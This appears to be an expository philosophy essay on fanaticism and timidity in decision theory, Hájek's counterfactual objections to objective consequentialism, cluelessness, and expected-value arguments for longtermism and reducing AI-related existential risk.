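They largely set aside intransitivity and focus on the drawbacks of the other two. Suppose you have a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that a 9.9 per cent chance of saving more lives, however many, would not be better. Now change the gamble so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 out of every 100 winning cases and 999 in the other. That is surely an improvement. Repeat the change, so that a win usually saves 100,000 people and occasionally 998. After 1,000 changes, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody. If every change was an improvement, the timid theory is wrong.

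Timidity also makes choices depend on places nobody can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy might contain a large population. Your first option creates a trillion times that many people here if the distant population exists. Your second option creates only as many people as the distant population would contain, and only in a case that is a trillion times less likely, where the distant population doesn't exist. The first option gives a far better chance of creating far more people. But if you count everyone in the universe, the second gives a very slightly higher chance that there will be a large population at all. A timid theory can therefore rank the first option no higher than the second, solely because of the possible population in the distant galaxy. This is a more general version of Wiblin's worry about aliens.

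A ceiling on value, the most natural source of timidity, can also make people extremely cautious. If 10 billion happy years are already close to the ceiling, it could be wrong to raise the prize for heads in a coin flip from 10 billion happy years to 10^80 if doing so also added one more second of misery on tails.

Recklessness has serious problems too. It allows a generalised St. Petersburg game that is better than every one of its possible results. Whatever you won in such a game, you would want to exchange it for a chance to play another. Recklessness about finite payoffs also leads, with very weak further assumptions, to preferring any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, as in Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything searching for infinite value, which they are almost certain is impossible.

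Timid theorists may face these costs too. You might apply expected utility theory to your uncertainty about which theory of value is true, and accept any ranking shared by all the theories you take seriously. If so, even a slight credence in a reckless theory makes your own preferences reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could take this as an objection to handling moral uncertainty that way.

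### Wilkinson's arguments

Wilkinson defends fanaticism outright. The main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, and spending it on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to prefer the research, but gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are good reasons to distrust quick reactions, but someone who has learned to take a 1 per cent risk seriously may still object to a gamble at one in 10^100.

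Wilkinson's first argument is the chain of trades, with lives in place of years. Wilkinson admits that an opponent might deny that each trade is an improvement, and so gives further arguments.

One argument for fanaticism starts from the idea that multiplying every value in two lotteries by the same positive number should not change which is better. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some probability no prize is large enough to beat saving 1,000 lives for certain. If we scale everything down, no prize at that probability beats saving one life, or even curing one headache. Yet at a high enough probability, a large enough prize does beat the sure thing. Somewhere in between, a minute change in probability must determine whether any prize can be large enough. To avoid this, an opponent of fanaticism has to let the ranking depend on scale, as theories with a ceiling on utility do.

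The argument Wilkinson finds most compelling extends Parfit's famous objection that our choices should not depend on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson uses the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose a risky option is not better than a safe one. If the past is uncertain enough, adding its unknown value to both options can make the risky one more likely to reach any given total, however high or low. Stochastic dominance, a principle that even many critics of expected utility accept, then implies that the risky option is better. But if you knew exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, the past would add the same fixed amount to both options, and the risky one would again be no better. So you would have to judge the risky option better now, while knowing that you would withdraw that judgment whatever the archaeologists found. Wilkinson thinks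 this is more absurd than fanaticism.

### Russell's objection and later replies

Russell (2021) shows in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind the galaxy and Indus Valley arguments conflict with fanaticism. The galaxy argument seems to rely on separability, the principle that what happens far away, beyond our influence, makes no difference to which option is better. Suppose a St. Petersburg game, W, creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy people. Two other games, X and Y, depend on W's result and an extra coin toss. X creates one person if the extra coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice W's result if it lands tails. Y swaps these two outcomes.

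X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but one fewer person in every outcome, so W is better than either. By separability, W here and another copy of W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But however the coins land, X and Y together create exactly twice as many people as W, the same total as the two copies of W. The principle leads to a contradiction, at least if only the number of happy people matters.

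If we restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, the galaxy argument works. Russell asks why anyone should accept the restricted principle after rejecting the general one, since the same intuition supports both.

The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Two independent St. Petersburg games, one with slightly larger prizes, are a counterexample. Whatever you learn the game with larger prizes pays, the amount is finite, and so no better than a chance to play the other game. But before you learn the amount, the game with larger prizes is plainly better. Fanaticism implies that games like these exist, so a fanatic cannot accept the principle that Wilkinson uses against everyone else. Here too, a weaker principle, with some extra assumptions, supports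 either fanaticism or its counterpart for very bad outcomes. Russell calls the situation "unstable" and does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

Wilkinson has since argued in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the argument's premises can be justified despite the objections of Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Given Russell's proof, this defence cannot use the principle about learning in its full strength.

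On the other side, Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool that people may set aside when values become huge. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* takes a similar line, with a comparison to Newton's mechanics. Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism affect only the less plausible moderate views, and that the others raise problems that fanatics face too. Setting decision theory aside works better against expected utility theory than against the devil's trades, because someone who abandons the theory must still turn down one of the tickets, take them all, or give up transitivity.

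Christian Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three very plausible principles: that rankings are not circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But in a short book, *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney argues that rationality does not require fanaticism. Rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, and only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its denial are irrational. This middle view fits the arguments on both sides better than either extreme, though it would allow two equally informed and rational people to choose differently between the 1,000 lives and the billion.

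Hájek and Jackson write that "the verdict is still out on fanaticism", and that rejecting it may prove worse than accepting it. They therefore doubt that rounding a low credence in God's existence down to 0 is the right reply to Pascal's wager.

This joint position is more cautious than Hájek's own premises allow. If utility has no ceiling and rationality requires maximising expected utility, fanaticism is true. To leave the question open, he has to doubt one of those two claims. He appears to doubt the second, since he and Jackson review the problems for expected utility theory in the chapter, including the St. Petersburg game, and conclude that the requirement to maximise expected utility seems false as it stands.

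## Longtermism, existential risk and AI

Hájek suggested that people might arrive at longtermism by checking an extreme case, in which an act's consequences count until the end of time. Later in the 80,000 Hours interview, he raised a problem for this long horizon with an argument about what it means for one act to have better consequences than another.

### The street or the pub

According to objective consequentialism, one act is better than another if and only if its consequences are better, counting everything until the end of history. Suppose you help an elderly woman across the street instead of going to the pub. Hájek accepts that there is a fact about how much good and bad follows from helping her. But you never went to the pub, so your going there has no consequences. Comparing the two acts therefore requires a fact about what would have happened if you had gone, and he doubts that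 there is one.

Hájek begins with a world in which some events happen by chance. If you never toss a fair coin, it isn't true that it would have landed heads if you had tossed it, because it might have landed tails. He thinks the same of a coin with a 99 per cent chance of heads. If a high chance were enough, we could say that each ticket in a cancelled million-ticket lottery would have lost, and it would follow that every ticket would have lost. He therefore counts "if P had happened, Q would have happened" as true only if the chance of Q given P was 1 at a time when P could still have either happened or not.

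Going to the pub would have affected a great many chance events. You would have delayed other people by a few seconds, which can change which sperm fertilises an egg, and so which child a couple has. That child's life would have affected other conceptions, and so on for the rest of history. Some of the possible futures include new Gandhis and Einsteins, and others include new Hitlers and Stalins. Hájek finds it wildly implausible that there is a fact about which of these futures would have happened.

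Most everyday counterfactuals are also false on this theory. "If I let go of this cup, it would fall" is false because a freak updraft might hold the cup up. Hájek says that such claims are close enough to the truth to be useful, much as tennis balls are close enough to being spheres. This defence does not work for objective consequentialism. The chance that the cup falls is very near 1, but any given complete history of the next thousand years has at most a minute chance of following a trip to the pub.

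A deterministic world suits objective consequentialism better, since the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one moment fix everything that follows. But "going to the pub" is still too unspecific to pick out one future. You might have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after 6:03, and over the centuries that could make an enormous difference. Even an exact description of your movements would leave out the other people, the dogs and the electrons, and Hájek said that determinism fixes the future only given the state of the whole world.

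One could fill the gap by assuming that everything else was just as it actually was at that moment. Each exact way of going to the pub would then have a definite future, but nobody can choose to arrive at the 17th millisecond rather than the 18th. The options people can choose are too loosely described to have a definite future. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness.

Cluelessness, the better-known problem, is a lack of knowledge. Suppose an oracle told you that arriving at the 17th millisecond would lead to a golden age and arriving at the 18th to a tyranny. You would no longer be clueless, but you still could not act on the advice. If Hájek is right, in a chancy world there would be no such fact for the oracle to tell you.

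Almost every moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so Hájek thinks the difficulty extends well beyond consequentialism. Someone who believes in keeping promises should still care if keeping one leads to a new Stalin. Staying at home doesn't avoid the problem, because that has long-run effects too. In the interview he allowed that someone who looks only at short-term consequences might escape, but in the abstract of his Simon Fraser talk he says that this repair "still fails". One possible reason is that, on his theory of counterfactuals, even a claim about what would happen in the next five minutes is strictly false if there was any chance of things going otherwise.

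### Are there facts about what would have happened?

Some philosophers accept the facts that Hájek rejects. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, calls them "counterfacts", basic facts about what would have happened that the ordinary facts do not settle. One of his examples uses the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, it seems that either both would have been French or they would not both have been French. Nothing we could discover seems to settle which, so Stefánsson proposes that a counterfact does. Similarly, a counterfact can make it true that a plate would have fallen if someone had dropped it. He notes that John Hawthorne hinted at a similar solution in 2005.

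Stefánsson admits that this view has a drawback, since it implies that there is a fact about exactly how someone would have dropped a plate that nobody dropped. Hájek takes the view seriously, since good philosophers hold it, but he doesn't accept it, partly because it adds so many facts to the world.

If there are counterfacts, objective consequentialism at least makes sense, and it may also avoid clumsiness. Suppose there is a fact about how you would have gone to the pub. Then deciding to go would by itself have brought about the future that follows from going in that way, and you would not have needed to control your timing to the millisecond. Hájek says in the abstract that clumsiness remains even if we grant the theory its foundations, but in the interview the problem arises only after he has replaced "going to the pub" with an exact description. Counterfacts would not solve cluelessness,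 because we would still have almost no idea which act leads to the better future, even though there would be a correct answer.

### From actual to expected consequences

Wiblin suggested fixing the problem differently, by averaging the consequences of the many ways of going to the pub, weighted by their probabilities, and comparing that average with the one for helping the woman. Hájek called this "a big improvement". It doesn't require a fact about which future the unchosen act would have brought, and going to the pub is something a person can choose. He would use reasonable subjective probabilities as the weights.

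Expected value may help with cluelessness as well. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, also considers helping an old lady across the road, and agrees that the effects on who is later born could easily outweigh the help itself. We can't count on the good and bad effects cancelling out. If 10,000 independent effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average, and this distance tends to grow with more effects. So we can't be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will actually turn out better.

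But the effects can cancel in expectation even if they don't cancel in fact. Helping the woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her. If the two are equally likely, the dictator adds the same expected harm to both options, and the difference between them is the foreseeable benefit of getting her across the road.

Greaves relies here on a principle of indifference, that we should give possibilities equal credence when our evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf. The probability that it is red seems to be one half, because it is either red or not, but it also seems to be much lower, because red is only one of many colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version of the principle must be right, since medical researchers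 usually start from probabilities that do not favour one result over another, and we trust their conclusions.

In a longer abstract for a talk in Melbourne, Hájek says that the principle has serious problems besides the well-known ones. But he also says that if nothing constrains people's probabilities, subjective consequentialism "does not deserve its title as a theory of moral action". So, like Greaves, he needs some rule about which credences are reasonable. An objection to the general principle would not be enough to refute Greaves, because she needs it only where the stories match exactly.

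Often the reasons to expect good long-run effects and the reasons to expect bad ones are not symmetrical. Bed nets that save children from malaria also affect the size of the population, perhaps for generations, and there are serious but different arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and does not claim to have solved it. It is a particular problem for longtermists, who need to identify acts with systematic effects on the far future. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, proposes that we set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. This could justify the common preference for helping people in the near term.

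Wiblin's repair has another drawback, as he and Hájek both recognised. It makes moral theory depend on expected value theory, whose problems nobody has solved. Expected value theory still needs a way to handle options with infinite or undefined expected value, and tiny chances of vast goods. These problems are more pressing for longtermists than for someone who considers only next year. The further ahead we look, the more people there may be, and the less confident we can be of affecting their lives in a particular way. If there is no limit to how many people there might be, something like the population version of the St. Petersburg game could arise.

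None of this refutes longtermism. Its philosophical defenders generally argue from expected value, so their arguments don't depend on there being a fact about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. But they still need a theory of expected value that can handle the very small probabilities and very large values in those arguments.

### The case for reducing existential risk

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill make the best-known argument of this kind in "The Case for Strong Longtermism". Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most, both to how good our options are and to what we should do. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains why the expected number of future lives is so large. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that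 makes 10^17 lives. Even if humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving that long, the expected number is:

0.001 × 10^17 = 10^14 lives

That is 100 trillion, and settling space or creating digital minds could increase it. The argument also needs the moral premise that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*.

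Even if the future population is large, we may not be able to do anything useful for it. Suppose, as in Wilkinson's example, that $2,000 spent on bed nets is certain to save one life. On the figures above, spending the money on preventing extinction has a higher expected value if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than one in 100 trillion. If every dollar of a billion-dollar programme contributes equally, the whole programme needs to reduce the probability by only about five in a billion.

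This threshold is very low, but it is very hard to tell whether a programme reaches it. Few people can distinguish a credence of one in a hundred million from one in a billion, and the decision could depend on that difference. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

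### The risk of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

The probability of a catastrophe is easy to confuse with the probability that a particular act prevents it. The first may not be small, and most people who work on AI safety do not think the risks they are trying to reduce are extremely remote. A 10 per cent risk of extinction, for example, would be far higher than Pascal's credence that the mugger will keep his promise, and much higher than the risk of some disasters that people insure their houses against.

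One person's chance of changing the outcome is much lower. If 10,000 researchers together reduced the risk by one percentage point, each researcher's equal share of the reduction would be one in a million. If a billion-dollar effort achieved the same reduction, a $2,000 donation would account for one in 50 million.

With chances of this size, however, the argument doesn't depend on a vast future. About eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction saves 8,000 in expectation, and one in 50 million saves 160. If these invented figures were roughly right, someone who cared only about people alive now would still have reason to choose the donation over the bed nets. The size of the future becomes decisive only if the donor's chance falls below about one in eight billion, which is also where the disputes about tiny probabilities matter most.

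Under a rule that ignored every chance below one in a million, each donor should keep the money, even if all the donations together would reduce the risk by a full percentage point. This is the same difficulty that arose earlier about dividing up large risks. A defender of the rule could apply it to the whole group of donors, but would then have to explain why an individual donor should reason as if deciding for everyone.

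### A pint to save humanity

Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, shows how little it takes to turn the longtermist calculation into a mugging. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. He says that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery is developing a vaccine, but it needs another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal's descendant gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, supposing that part is true, gives the rest of the story one in a million. The stranger then points out that ten quadrillion people could live in the future:

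10^−9 × 10^−6 × 10^16 = 10 lives

Pascal's descendant objects that humanity will probably die out from some other cause anyway. He puts the probability at 99 per cent, which reduces the expected value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, this is still 2,000 days (Balfour mistakenly gives 200), so he buys the beer.

The stranger leaves with a worse warning, that every choice will be a mugging from now on. If Pascal's descendant drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. He replies that this shop's calming blue packaging might stop some future leader from making a rash decision, whereas the other shop's packaging is bright orange. He hopes the two risks balance, but the stranger sees no reason why they should be exactly equal. With so many lives at stake, the slightest difference would determine which shop to choose.

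Greaves's argument from parallel stories helps only partly. Either trip might delay a stranger and change which child that stranger has, and those possibilities plausibly cancel. But the diplomat and the blue packaging are different kinds of reason, as in complex cluelessness, though far less serious. Expansive longtermists, who let the far future decide every choice, have to deal with such reasons. The grocery example is less of a problem for someone who applies longtermism only to large donations or a choice of career, but they must explain why the argument stops there.

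A common reply is that most small probabilities are not Pascalian. Pilots rehearse for engine failure even though jet engines rarely fail, and astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation even though a collision in the next century is extremely unlikely. Nobody considers either precaution a case of Pascal's mugging. Similarly, a single vote has perhaps a one-in-several-million chance of deciding a national election, but it can still be worth casting because the result affects millions of people.

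The strength of the evidence for a probability may matter more than the probability's size. An estimate of one in a trillion would deserve serious attention if it were based on good records of asteroid orbits. Pascal's descendant in the pub makes up both of his numbers, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of a million. Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI fall somewhere between these cases, because researchers have no past extinctions of this kind to count but can study AI systems and assess arguments.

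This distinction explains why the mugging seems foolish, but it doesn't by itself show what is wrong with the calculation. Expected utility theory treats a credence of one in a quadrillion the same way whether it comes from astronomy or from a conversation over beer. To refuse the pint, Pascal's descendant must either argue that his credence should have been much lower or give up the theory in such cases.

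### What Hájek has said about AI

Near the end of their chapter, Hájek and Jackson survey arguments that resemble Pascal's wager, including some about AI. Earlier examples include Anthony Kenny's claim that a worldwide nuclear war would have infinitely negative utility, and the argument that we should ban DNA research in case it creates a bacterium that kills everyone. They then say that some people draw a similar conclusion about AI, and cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the view that we should proceed with extreme caution. Derek Leben compares AI directly to the wager in a 2020 article, arguing that its risks outweigh its benefits because developing it might lead to an infinite loss. Hájek and Jackson describe these arguments without endorsing them.

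Leben's version is open to Hájek's objection to Pascal, although the chapter does not apply it here. If any chance of an infinite loss makes an option infinitely bad, then banning AI is infinitely bad too, since someone might break the ban, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer it. An argument from a 10 per cent risk of a finite catastrophe does not have this flaw, because reducing the risk to 5 per cent raises the expected value.

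Hájek does not rank AI safety against malaria prevention, or one existential risk against another, in the chapter, the interview or the abstracts of his talk.
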